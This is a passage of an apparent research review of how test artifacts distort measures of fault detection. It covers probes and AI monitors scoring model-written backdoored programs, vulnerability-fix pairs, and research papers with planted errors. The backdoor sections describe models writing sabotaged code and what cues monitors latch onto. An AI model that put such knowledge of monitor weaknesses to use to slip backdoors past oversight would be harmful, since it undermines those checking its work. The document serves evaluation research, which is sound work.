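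The probe reached an AUROC of 0.806. With shuffled labels, 95% of the runs scored 0.541 or less. Twenty-four published monitors had a median AUROC of 0.610 on the same programs, and the probe beat 20 of them. The comparison is a little unfair to the monitors because the probe was trained on this dataset and they worked from a prompt.

The probe could still have been detecting the backdoors themselves. The words that most strongly indicated a faulty program included "if", "and" and "==", which programmers use to add special cases, and a backdoor is often a special case. Debsarkar and Nahata checked this using backdoors that never take effect. Given an honest and a backdoored solution to the same problem, a bag-of-words probe ranked the backdoored one as more suspicious in 93.5% of pairs when the backdoor worked and 87.9% when it didn't, so most of the signal remains without a working fault.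 The signal also carries over between authors. A probe trained on backdoors from one group of models ranked 96.9% of pairs correctly when the backdoors came from another source.

### Problems that resisted a backdoor

The choice of items also leaks the label. A test problem went into the faulty class only if its backdoor worked. The backdoor failed in 720 of the 892 test problems that had one, and each of those 720 contributed its human solution to the honest class. The label therefore depends partly on how hard a problem was to sabotage. Backdoors are easier to plant when there are few tests to pass, and problems in the faulty class have about 21 test cases on average, compared with 39 in the honest class.

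Debsarkar and Nahata gave a second classifier each problem's difficulty, number of test cases and statement length, but no code. When cross-validated within the test set, it scored 0.766 and also beat 20 of the 24 monitors.

The same classifier scored 0.298 when trained on problems outside the test set. The honest examples in that training data came from problems that the test set's filter had removed. Many of these had only two or three tests, so having few tests predicted "honest". Training only on problems with at least four tests raised the score to 0.629. A tester who saw only the 0.298 score and worried only about scores above 0.5 would have missed the leak.

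Pairing an honest and a faulty solution to every problem removes this leak completely, and the second classifier then scores exactly 0.5.

### One model writes both versions

To remove the contrast between authors, Debsarkar and Nahata had one model, Claude Sonnet 5, write both an honest and a backdoored solution to each problem, in separate requests. They repeated this with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They kept the problems where both solutions passed the public tests, and fitted the same bag-of-words probe to the rebuilt pairs and to the original pairs for those problems. Their measure of what survives is:

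ρ = (rebuilt AUROC − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

Here ρ is the fraction of the probe's advantage over guessing that remains after the rebuild. It is 0 if the probe can no longer do better than chance and 1 if the rebuild made no difference. For Sonnet 5, the probe scored 0.865 on the original pairs and 0.750 on the rebuilt ones, so ρ is 0.250 / 0.365, or about 0.685. (Debsarkar and Nahata report 0.687, presumably from unrounded scores.)

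| Author of both versions | Pairs | Original AUROC | Rebuilt AUROC | ρ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 623 | 0.865 | 0.750 | 0.687 (0.625–0.755) |
| Sonnet 5, matched prompt | 586 | 0.861 | 0.641 | 0.390 (0.326–0.454) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 611 | 0.856 | 0.534 | 0.097 (0.044–0.150) |
| Haiku 4.5, matched prompt | 562 | 0.854 | 0.539 | 0.110 (0.055–0.165) |
| Sonnet 5, working faults only | 99 | 0.789 | 0.749 | 0.861 (0.662–1.089) |
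| Sonnet 5, working faults only, matched prompt | 96 | 0.791 | 0.693 | 0.662 (0.494–0.856) |

Having Sonnet 5 write both versions removed only about a third of the advantage. Much of the rest came from the wording of the requests. Sonnet 5 put its code in a function called "main" in 67% of its backdoored programs but in only 38.5% of its honest ones. When Debsarkar and Nahata requested the honest solutions with the backdoor prompt, minus its request for a flaw, ρ fell to 0.390. The probe could also tell correct honest solutions written under this prompt from those written under the original honest prompt, with an AUROC of 0.600, although neither set had a planted fault.

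Haiku 4.5 hardly needed the matched prompt. It never used the "main" layout, and it read its input the same way in every program. The probe couldn't distinguish the honest solutions it wrote under one prompt from those it wrote under the other (AUROC 0.492). Two models from the same company therefore left very different amounts of leakage under identical instructions, and a tester would have had to run the probe to find out which model left more.

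Some leakage remained even with matched prompts. Variable and function names account for part of it. With the original prompts, replacing these names with placeholders lowered Sonnet 5's score from 0.750 to 0.699, while hiding numbers or comparison operators changed it by at most 0.002. Length can also distinguish the classes even when they share authors. In five collections of tasks for AI agents, the same three models wrote both classes, but character count alone still separated the classes in four, with an AUROC as high as 0.802.

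### The few faults that worked

In the first four rows of the table, only 14 of Sonnet 5's 623 backdoors and 2 of Haiku 4.5's 611 worked, so these rows mostly compare honest programs with failed backdoor attempts. This is useful for studying artifacts, because the probe has few working faults to find, but it doesn't show what happens when the faults work. Debsarkar and Nahata therefore collected working backdoors over repeated attempts and found at least one for 99 problems. On those problems, ρ was 0.861, or 0.662 with matched prompts.

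The probe's score on the rebuilt pairs was essentially the same as before (0.749 against 0.750), but its score on the original pairs fell from 0.865 to 0.789, which made the denominator of ρ smaller. The resulting change in ρ doesn't by itself show that working faults are easier to recognise by their vocabulary. The smaller sample can explain the fall, because a probe fitted to random sets of 99 original pairs averages 0.773. But the smaller sample should have lowered the rebuilt score too, and it didn't, so these rebuilt pairs do seem to be easier in some way.

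The choice of problems is a plausible reason why ρ differs between Sonnet 5's two sets. On the 64 problems that appear in both sets, ρ is 0.82 with the first attempts and 0.75 with the working backdoors. On the 35 problems that appear only in the working set, ρ is 1.09. The problems in which Sonnet 5 managed to plant a working backdoor may be unusual, which would be another selection effect.

The intervals are wide, so none of these differences is well established. For working faults, the experiment doesn't show that a shared author helps, because the interval for 0.861 includes 1. There is evidence that a shared author and a matched prompt help together, because the interval for the combination has an upper end of 0.856, which is below 1.

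### Swapping one class at a time

The rebuild replaced the faulty programs along with the honest ones. The probe's score might have dropped because the authors now matched, or because Sonnet 5's faulty programs gave it less to work with. Debsarkar and Nahata separated these explanations by combining each honest class with each faulty class. These are the probe's scores on the 99 problems with working backdoors:

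| Author of the honest programs | Backdoors by older models | Backdoors by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.789 | 0.953 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.905 | 0.749 |

Pairing Sonnet 5's backdoored programs with human code gave the highest of the four scores, so the probe did not find those programs hard to recognise. The same programs scored 0.749 when Sonnet 5 had also written the honest ones, so the probe depends on the contrast between authors. On the 623 problems where nearly every backdoor had failed, human code against Sonnet 5's scored 0.981, which is close to perfect separation of "honest" from "sabotaged" in a collection with only 14 working backdoors.

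The original pairs also have different authors on the two sides, so that difference alone doesn't explain why 0.953 is so much higher than 0.789. Part of the reason is probably that the original backdoors came from a mixture of models, and some were much easier for the probe than others. Against the same human code, it scored 0.931 on o3-mini's backdoors and 0.748 on GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A single author gives the probe one set of habits to learn, which should matter most when it has only 99 pairs to learn from. The score also rose, from 0.874 to 0.961, when Debsarkar and Nahata replaced the human solutions to 668 problems with honest solutions written by another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

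Updating an old test by replacing its faults with ones written by a newer model, while keeping the human-written clean items, could make the leak much worse.

### Faulty programs without a valid fault

The dataset counts a backdoor as working if the program's answer on a chosen input differs from an honest program's answer. It doesn't check whether the problem allows that input. For example, if the problem states that M is never larger than N, a program can print anything when M is larger without being wrong.

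Debsarkar and Nahata had Claude models write a validator for each problem, a small program that decides whether an input is legal. They then looked for a legal input on which the backdoored program disagreed with the majority of human solutions. Of the 172 supposedly faulty programs in the standard test set, 24 failed the check. For 17 of these, the only evidence of a fault was an illegal input. The other seven gave a wrong answer on a public test, which a backdoored program should pass. The dataset had missed these wrong answers because it compared numbers too loosely, accepting 47610330 where the answer was 47610390. The search for legal inputs was short, so a few of the 17 may have a real fault that it didn't find.

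Removing the 24 programs barely changed the results. The probe's AUROC became 0.817, and the monitors' scores rose by a median of 0.010. Invalid faults distort results more when a tester compares two sets of faults. Among the 99 problems with supposedly working backdoors, 40 of Sonnet 5's failed the check and only 14 of the older models' did, so a detector that correctly ignored the failed backdoors would have appeared to miss far more of Sonnet 5's.

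### A monitor that ignored the authors

Debsarkar and Nahata also prompted Sonnet 5 to act as a monitor, and authorship hardly affected its results. It scored 0.944 on the original pairs with working backdoors and 0.966 after they replaced the human solutions with ones Sonnet 5 wrote. That difference is within the noise from scoring the same programs twice. The same swap raised the bag-of-words probe's score from 0.789 to 0.905.

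The failed backdoors support the same reading. The 623 rebuilt pairs had almost no working faults, so a detector that reacts to faults should score close to chance on them. The Sonnet 5 monitor scored 0.566 and the probe 0.750.

The results are harder to interpret because Sonnet 5 was judging some of its own code. When Sonnet 5's backdoored programs were paired with either its own honest programs or human ones, it scored 0.065 higher as a monitor with its own, and Debsarkar and Nahata suspect that it slightly prefers its own work. They ran only one other monitor, Haiku 4.5, and trained neither. They do not claim that the published monitors rely on authorship. The greater worry is that a monitor trained or tuned on these pairs could learn to rely on it, since the bag-of-words probe shows how much this shortcut could raise its score.

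### Pairs from vulnerability fixes

Security fixes provide pairs in which nobody planted the fault. The usual starting point is PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built from repairs to open-source C and C++ programs and described in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Each of its 5,480 pairs contains a function before and after a fix, and the two versions share at least 80% of their text. They also share a project, a purpose and usually most of an author's style, so they match more closely than two separately written programs could.

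Ding and colleagues used two rules to reduce the labelling errors that affect older collections. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one the security fix changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it. Three reviewers checked samples of 50 functions and agreed with 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second.

In these pairs, the clean version was made by editing the faulty one, the reverse of planting a fault, so traces of editing appear in the clean version. Flagging any added code would therefore help a detector on planted faults but hurt it on fixes. Running a detector on both kinds of pair is a simple way to check for this, although the faults themselves also differ.

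The most obvious trace of a fix is length. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, found that the fixed version is longer in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs. Across the whole dataset, however, 9.38% of the longest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with only 0.27% of the shortest fifth. A detector trained on the whole dataset learns to associate length with vulnerability, and then rates the repaired function as more likely to be vulnerable than the broken one.

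Bian and colleagues call this *fix reversal*. They trained four small code models on PrimeVul, and each scored the vulnerable version higher in fewer than half of the 564 test pairs. CodeBERT, one of the four, did so in 25.8% of the pairs where the fix had made the function more than 15% longer.

Bian and colleagues confirmed the cause with what amounts to a sham edit. In 133 pairs where the fixed version was longer, they padded the vulnerable version with comments from unrelated functions until the length gap was the same size but reversed. The comments don't change what the program does, but the share of pairs the models ranked correctly rose from 12–28% to 59–91%. When they added the same padding to both versions, the models still ranked most pairs incorrectly.

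Testers can't always tell which differences they should remove from pairs like these. Ouchebara and Dupont report that 42.3% of the fixes for memory leaks only add code, as do 39.6% of the fixes for null-pointer errors, in which a program uses a pointer that doesn't point to anything. In such cases, the missing code is the fault. Padding the vulnerable version with comments equalises the lengths, but a detector can still check whether the added code is present. The vulnerable version would need a harmless check of its own, as with the login program discussed earlier.

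*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* shows how much such a cue can affect results. It tests simple classifiers, trained on the internal representations of 67 language models, on picking the vulnerable function in each pair. On pairs whose lengths differ by less than 5%, the median classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that counts words, so length alone did not explain its accuracy. But the median fell to 55% on the 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, because the classifiers had mostly learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add.

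### Pairwise scores and ordinary ones

In an ordinary test of vulnerability detection, most clean functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones. In Ouchebara and Dupont's full C and C++ dataset, 93% of the clean functions come from the same file as a vulnerable function but were not part of the fix. A detector can do quite well on such data by recognising the sort of function that tends to have vulnerabilities.

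Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier to detect vulnerabilities using only 23 simple measurements of a function, such as the number of loops, local variables and return statements. On PrimeVul's ordinary test, it did almost as well as the best language model they tested, with an F1 score of 20.3 out of 100 compared with 20.7. F1 combines the share of vulnerabilities found with the share of flags that are correct. A classifier using a single measurement achieved over 90% of the language models' performance.

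Matched pairs are much harder to tell apart than unmatched items. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to rank functions for closer inspection. The model separated vulnerable functions from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.73, but its AUROC was only 0.56 when separating vulnerable functions from their own fixed versions.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score* uses the same answers to calculate both F1 and the Both-Correct Rate, the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right. It tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on pairs from six collections. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.68 (out of 1), while their Both-Correct Rates ranged from 0.06 to 0.25. On the largest collection, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, at 0.672, but it got both versions right in only 11.1% of pairs and flagged both in 81.9%. A detector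 that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667 on such a test, so GPT-5.2's lead is weak evidence that it can find vulnerabilities.

A low Both-Correct Rate also needs careful interpretation. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4 got both versions right in 12.94% of PrimeVul's pairs, compared with 22.70% for random guessing, and concluded that it could not outperform a random guess. But random guessing also gets both versions wrong in about a quarter of the pairs, while GPT-4 did so in only 8.33%. A detector that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p gets both versions right in p(1 − p) of the pairs and both wrong equally often. Subtracting the both-wrong rate from the both-correct rate therefore removes the effect of guessing. By this measure, GPT-4 has a small advantage of 4.6 percentage points over random guessing, which averages zero.

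By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15.8 points on the largest collection (17.7% correct and 1.9% reversed) and GPT-5.2 scored 9.2. Of the 68 models the paper tested on it, 37 had a difference that could be zero. Nearly all of them gave the versions with and without the fix the same verdict more often than chance would predict.

These figures probably understate what current systems can do. The models saw one function at a time, without the rest of the program, whereas some agents can search a whole project and test their suspicions. De Wachter and colleagues cite a run by OpenAI in which a specialised model confirmed and patched 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Nobody measured how well human experts do on the pairs used to test the models.

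Newer collections mostly try to improve the labels and the separation between training and test data. CleanVul and TitanVul use language models to check the labels, and Ouchebara and Dupont put the resulting accuracy at 90.6% and 94%. Their own dataset, VulSpot, keeps doubtful labels but grades them by confidence. It also removes near-copies across the split between training and test data. When the split was random except that functions from the same fix stayed together, 16% of the vulnerable test functions still had a near-copy in the training data. A monthly update adds recent fixes, so testers can use pairs published after a model's training ended. VulSpot covers a narrower range of programs, however, since the Linux kernel supplies 75.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in the full version.

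### Human bugs and model-made bugs

Fix pairs contain mistakes that people made by accident, while most planted faults now come from language models following instructions. To learn whether a detector handles the two differently, a tester needs both kinds of bug in comparable programs. *Tricky²* comes close to providing this. It starts from 3,043 buggy programs that people submitted to programming contests and 1,361 corrected ones. GPT-5 and the smaller OpenAI-oss-20b then each made a version of every program with one bug added. The full set has 11,851 buggy programs with human bugs, model-made bugs or both, and all the versions for a given task share the same tests.

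Model-written and human code may differ considerably. *Tricky²* cites earlier studies in which model-written code was simpler and easier to maintain than human code, but more prone to unused structures and serious security flaws. Those studies looked at ordinary coding, but the models in *Tricky²* were trying to introduce errors, so their bugs differ from the human ones in intent as well as authorship.

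In a small trial on 135 programs in *Tricky²*, a model repaired programs with only human or only model-made bugs more often than programs with both. It repaired none of the mixed C++ programs. The paper suggests that the two kinds of bug interact, but the mixed programs also contain at least one more bug than the others, which could be enough to make them harder to repair. Adding a model-made bug to a program that already has one would be a fairer comparison. The automatic checks only tested whether each altered program compiles, so some of the added "bugs" may have no effect.

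The collection would be useful for testing detectors because the corrected program can be the clean version for both kinds of bug. The false-alarm rate is then the same for both, so any difference in the detector's scores must come from the buggy versions. The model-made bugs would still have traces of a model's editing that the human bugs lack, so a tester should also have the same model make a sham edit to the corrected program.

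## Research papers with planted errors and harmless edits

Anyone can run a backdoored program and see that it gives a wrong answer, but a reader usually has to notice a false conclusion in a research paper. Medical journals were planting errors in manuscripts to test their reviewers well before language models could write reviews. Few of these tests, old or new, include a version with harmless edits and no planted errors.

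### Human reviewers

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper about to appear in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. The trial compared reviewers who knew the authors' names with those who didn't, and reviewers who had to sign their reports with those who could stay anonymous. Neither condition made a clear difference to the number of weaknesses found. This comparison didn't need a clean twin, because every group read the same altered manuscript. But the trial didn't include the unaltered paper, so it can't show how much the same reviewers would have criticized that version.

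Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) used the same approach in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They sent 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors, and trained some of the reviewers after the first paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Those who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't. They may have rejected the papers because of the errors, or they may have been harsh reviewers who criticise a lot and reject most papers. A clean version would help separate these explanations, because harsh reviewers would tend to reject that too.

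Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) used a matched pair in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, but they varied the trial's result and kept the planted errors the same. They wrote two versions of a report on a fictitious trial of antibiotics in surgery, with identical methods sections. In one, the treatment worked better than the alternative, and in the other there was no difference. About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. Reviewers of the positive version also scored the methods section higher (8.24 against 7.53 out of 10) and found about half as many errors (0.41 against 0.85 on average).

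Neither version was fault-free, so this trial can't give a false-alarm rate either, but it does show a problem for clean twins. The false exclusion rule in the sleep study makes the app look effective. If reviewers go easier on positive results, they will read the faulty report less critically than its clean twin, and the measured fault effect will be too small. The tester can't match the results without removing a consequence of the fault, but could make some of the planted faults hide a real benefit instead. This would show how much the reviewers' leniency matters.

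### Broken reasoning and harmless edits

Dycke and Gurevych ran the most careful experiment using harmless edits in research papers. They tested whether automatic reviewers, AI systems that write full reviews of papers, react to faulty reasoning. They started with 133 accepted papers from conferences on AI and language processing, and described each paper's reasoning as a chain that is sound only if every link holds. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support the finding that the paper presents as its contribution.

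A language model, GPT-4o-mini, broke one link at a time and then carried the change through the text, which gave 391 faulty versions.

| What the model altered | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A finding | Turned a correlation into a cause, reversed a cause, or dropped a condition | A system that beat certain kinds of rival now beats all existing models |
| A conclusion | Added a result that the experiments don't support | A 5% gain on one test comes with an invented 7% gain |
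| A result | Weakened or reversed it, and left the conclusion alone | A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

They also made 540 versions with harmless edits of four kinds. For the first three, a smaller model, Phi-4, switched sentences between active and passive voice in 40% of the paragraphs, switched between American and British spelling in 40%, or added minor spelling and grammar mistakes to 20%. The fourth kind changed the layout by adding spaces at random and moving tables and figure captions to the end.

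Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed every version separately. Nine used a general-purpose model with a single prompt, one had several AI agents discuss the paper, and two used models trained on peer reviews. For each edited version, Dycke and Gurevych compared the review with the same system's review of the original by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. If a system detects broken reasoning, its review should contain more comments about soundness, a smaller share of positive statements, and a lower score.

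The edited versions of one paper aren't independent, because each is compared with the same review of the original. If that review happened to be unusually harsh, all the edited versions will look as though editing had improved the paper. A mixed-effects model allows for this. In simplified form:

change in the review = a + b × faulty + u + e

Here "faulty" is 1 for a faulty version and 0 for a harmlessly edited one, u is a shift shared by all versions of the same paper, and e is the remaining noise. The coefficient b is the fault effect from the three-version comparison, measured on reviews instead of flags. The analysis tests whether b differs from zero.

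Chance could explain the results for all twelve reviewers on all three measures. Two of the 36 p-values were below 0.05 before correction for multiple testing, about as many as chance would produce (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), and the smallest corrected value was 0.068.

### Could the test have found an effect?

A null result like this might only mean that the measures are too crude. Dycke and Gurevych checked this with an artificial reviewer that paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper for every edited version. For faulty versions, it also added a comment about the planted fault and lowered the score by a random amount. The effect was highly significant on all three measures.

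Each effect is expressed in standard deviations, which here measure the ordinary variation between reviews of harmlessly edited versions. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was 1.70 standard deviations for the artificial reviewer and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the real ones. With 391 faulty and 540 harmless versions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(1/391 + 1/540), or 0.066 standard deviations, if we ignore the grouping by paper. A single test would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.19. The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out a strong reaction to the faults from the real reviewers, but not a weak one.

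However, the artificial reviewer makes the test look more sensitive than it was, because its reviews of different versions were paraphrases of one another. The researchers measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of points they share divided by the number of distinct points across both. It was 0.96 for the artificial reviewer and between 0.27 and 0.57 for the real ones they checked. One extra comment is much easier to detect when the rest of the review stays the same than when the review changes after every harmless edit, such as moving a table. A fairer check would add the comment about the fault to each real reviewer's own reviews of the faulty versions and see whether the test still found it.

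The low overlap suggests that harmless changes to a paper can substantially alter an automatic review. Dycke and Gurevych recommend reviewing several harmlessly edited versions of each paper and reporting the average. Some of the variation may be unrelated to the edits, though, because the two systems trained on peer reviews generate text partly at random and would probably produce a different review if given the same paper again. Reviewing the unedited original twice would show how much the reviews vary without any edits.

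### How well the two kinds of edit match

The harmless edits aren't close copies of the faulty ones.

| | Faulty versions | Harmless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of edits | 2.59 | 5.81 |
| Average edit distance from the original | 579 | 771 |
| Model that made the edits | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4 |
| Location | Passages tied to the main finding | Random paragraphs, or the layout |

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Although the distances vary widely within each group, with standard deviations of more than 1,000, the harmless versions have over twice as many edits as the versions with planted errors. Dycke and Gurevych nonetheless call the amounts of editing comparable.

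This mismatch would mostly hide the effect of a fault. If reviewers lower their scores a little for any untidy paper, the harmless versions would score lower too, because they have more edits and some have deliberate spelling mistakes. That would shrink the gap between them and the faulty versions. Extra editing could also make reviews of the harmless versions more variable without making them harsher, which would make a real difference harder to detect. The mismatch could exaggerate the effect only if the harmless edits improved the reviews, for instance because Phi-4 made some clumsy sentences easier to read.

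For most of the reviewers, harmless edits changed the three measures by close to zero on average compared with the untouched originals, so a general dislike of edited papers can't have hidden much. The edits could still have added variability.

The difference in editing models is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the passages about the paper's main finding, and if its prose made them more persuasive, that could have cancelled the fault's damage. The harmless edits wouldn't reveal this, because a different model made them in different places. A reviewer's preference for its own model's writing could have a similar effect, since GPT-4o-mini would rate the faulty versions more favorably and Phi-4 the harmless ones. Both models served as reviewers, and neither showed a significant difference on any measure, which is some evidence against a strong preference. The direct solution is to have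 GPT-4o-mini reword the same passages without changing their claims.

Other features of the experiment favour a null result. About a tenth of the faults that annotators checked didn't damage the paper, which dilutes the average effect by roughly that much. The researchers truncated papers that were too long for a model to handle well, so some reviewers may never have seen the altered passage. If a reviewer replaces a generic complaint about the experiments with a precise comment on the fault, its review is better, but the number of soundness comments stays the same.

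The task matters most, because it asked the systems to write a review, not to look for errors. A reviewer might notice an overstated claim but decide that weak novelty deserves the space. Dycke and Gurevych accept this, so they look at average changes in the reviews instead of checking whether each one mentions the fault. Their result is good evidence about the reviews these systems wrote in mid-2025, when GPT-4.1 was the newest OpenAI model in the test. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could find the same faults if told to look, and it doesn't cover models released since.

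### Errors selected for difficulty

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) told models to look for errors. Their benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each, and a model has to quote up to ten passages that contain errors, most serious first. They cite earlier work by Liu and Shah on 13 papers, in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a general review but did better when asked specifically for errors.

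They began with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each listed the main claims of every paper and then altered the text to undermine one claim at a time. One of these papers is about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's work. Reviewers bid for papers, and the conference assigns papers using a similarity score. If T is how well a paper's text matches the reviewer's expertise, the score is:

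original: T/2 without a bid, T with a bid

altered: T/2 without a bid, T/2 + 0.1 with a bid

For an average T of 0.52, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 in the original but only to 0.36 in the altered version. Bidding now has much less influence, so the paper's claim that colluders could obtain up to 30% of their targets by bidding is no longer believable. The altered formula looks ordinary, and a reader has to think through its consequences to notice the error.

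Most of the planted errors were easier than this, and Xi and colleagues removed as many of the easy ones as they could.

| Errors remaining | Planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| After planting | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After the ease filters | 1,560 | 632 |
| After producing a readable PDF | 1,287 | 468 |

In the validity check, a fresh copy of the planting model judges whether the altered text explicitly reveals its own error or only points out a weakness the paper already had. In the ease filters that follow, the model first judges whether the error would be too easy to find. It is then given the altered paper, told that someone has broken a claim, and asked to locate the error. If it succeeds, the error is dropped. Xi and colleagues then chose one error at random for each paper that still had any.

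These filters catch an insertion artifact only if it helps the planting model find the error. If GPT-5 always adds a justifying clause to a passage it has corrupted, but doesn't treat such clauses as suspicious, the filters will miss them all, and a detector trained on the benchmark could learn to use them. The filters could even make artifacts more important, because they leave the subtle faults, where artifacts help a detector most. The planting prompt includes an instruction to avoid grammatical slips and obvious contradictions, which should help, but nobody has compared the altered passages with harmless rewrites by the same model.

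The filters also change what a score means. In late 2025 tests, GPT-5 did best, locating 39.1% of the errors in ten attempts. Because those errors had been selected for difficulty, this isn't an estimate of how many errors GPT-5 would find in an ordinary paper, or even among the original 13,179 planted errors.

The selection is also not very stable. GPT-5 located 30.9% of the errors it had planted itself, although each was in the benchmark because GPT-5 had missed it during filtering. This may be partly because the main test had somewhat looser matching criteria and used PDFs instead of source files. But models' answers also vary from run to run, so GPT-5 may usually find an error that it missed once.

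### Long lists of suspicious passages

The benchmark doesn't include clean versions of the altered papers, so it can't show how a model would respond to a sound paper. This makes the model ranking hard to interpret.

| Model (2025) | Found with the first passage | Found within ten passages | Typical number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% | 9 |
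| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% | 4 |

The two models with the highest scores in the third column each quote about nine passages per paper. When only the first passage counts, GPT-5 is barely ahead of Grok 4, and DeepSeek falls behind Gemini. The scoring doesn't penalize wrong passages, so a model can gain by listing more. Xi and colleagues sensibly present the number of passages as the amount of checking a human would have to do. They could also have given the models the original papers. If GPT-5 quotes nine passages from those too, a long list from GPT-5 doesn't indicate that a paper has a serious error.

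A model also gets credit for quoting the right passage even if it misidentifies the problem. In the collusion example, Grok 4's sixth passage contained the altered formula, and the overlap in wording was enough for a success. The accepted passages for that paper included several statements of the 30% claim, some unchanged from the original text. A model that flags every headline claim could therefore succeed without checking the formula. Running it on the clean version would expose this, because it would quote the same sentences there.

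Scores depended on which model had planted the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 located 25.0% of the errors planted by Gemini and 15.5% of those planted by GPT-5, while DeepSeek located 39.3% and 28.3%, respectively. Xi and colleagues estimated the difference with a logistic regression, excluding cases where a model searched for errors it had planted itself. With ten passages allowed, the coefficient for GPT-5's errors was −0.49, so the odds of finding one were about 0.61 (e^−0.49) times the odds of finding one of Gemini's.

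This may be due to GPT-5's stricter filter rather than to subtler planted errors. GPT-5 was also a better detector than Gemini, so its filter left 7% of its errors, compared with 39% of Gemini's. Xi and colleagues raise this possibility, and a second benchmark supports it.

### Ten errors in one paper

Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PaperAudit-Bench*, had eight models plant errors in 220 papers from three AI conferences. Each model put 10 to 20 errors into a paper, and more than ten usually survived quality checks that removed failed and implausible ones. Unlike *FLAWS*, *PaperAudit-Bench* did not filter out errors that the planting model could find. GPT-5's errors were the easiest to detect here. In a test that went through each paper section by section, the detectors found an average of 62% of GPT-5's errors, compared with 43% of Grok 4's, which were the hardest. The filter therefore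 probably explains much of the apparent subtlety of GPT-5's errors in *FLAWS*.

The model used to plant the errors can also change which detector looks best. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for models that read the whole paper in one pass. A finding counts as correct only if it matches a planted error.

| Detector (2025 models) | Errors planted by GPT-5 | Errors planted by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
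|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1 | 47.3 |

Claude came seventh out of ten detectors on errors that GPT-5 planted and first on errors it had planted itself. Tu and colleagues suggest that planting and detecting may draw on the same habits. Claude might plant and look for the same kinds of mistake, or it might flag passages it has rewritten, whether or not they contain a mistake. Testing it on its own harmless edits would distinguish these explanations, since only the second predicts that it would flag them too. In their regression, Xi and colleagues left out results where the same model planted and searched for the errors, which seems wise until someone runs that test.

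Detectors also found exaggerated claims and misleading wording less often than faults in a method's logic. GPT-5, for example, found 78% of the errors in method logic that it had planted, but 59% of the distorted claims and 45% of the cases of misleading rhetoric. Many of the faults in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment were overstated findings or conclusions, which models find relatively hard to detect even when they are looking for errors.

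### Lower scores without a harmless edit

Tu and colleagues also had automatic reviewers score the original and corrupted papers out of 10. One version of the reviewer simply wrote a review. The other, PaperAudit-Review, revised that review after reading reports on the paper's likely errors and its novelty. These are the average overall scores for the ICML papers:

| Reviewer | Original | Errors by GPT-5 | Errors by o4-mini |
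|---|---|---|---|
| Plain review, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 7.78 | 7.48 |
| Plain review, GPT-5 | 7.27 | 6.63 | 6.41 |
| PaperAudit-Review, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.81 | 6.31 | 6.07 |
| PaperAudit-Review, GPT-5 | 6.93 | 6.45 | 6.28 |

Every reviewer scored the corrupted papers lower, by 0.42 to 0.86 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dycke and Gurevych, who found no reaction at all, because these papers had ten or more errors each, compared with one in theirs, and the reviewing models were considerably stronger.

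The comparison also includes no papers with harmless edits, so the drop in the table combines the effect of the faults with the effect of a model having rewritten ten or more passages. The rewriting may have a noticeable effect, because in the plain reviews of papers corrupted by GPT-5, both reviewing models lowered the clarity score more than the technical quality score (1.13 against 0.90 points for Gemini, and 1.02 against 0.88 for GPT-5). The faults could also explain this, since contradictions make a paper less clear. Testing papers with ten harmless rewrites by the same model would separate the two effects.

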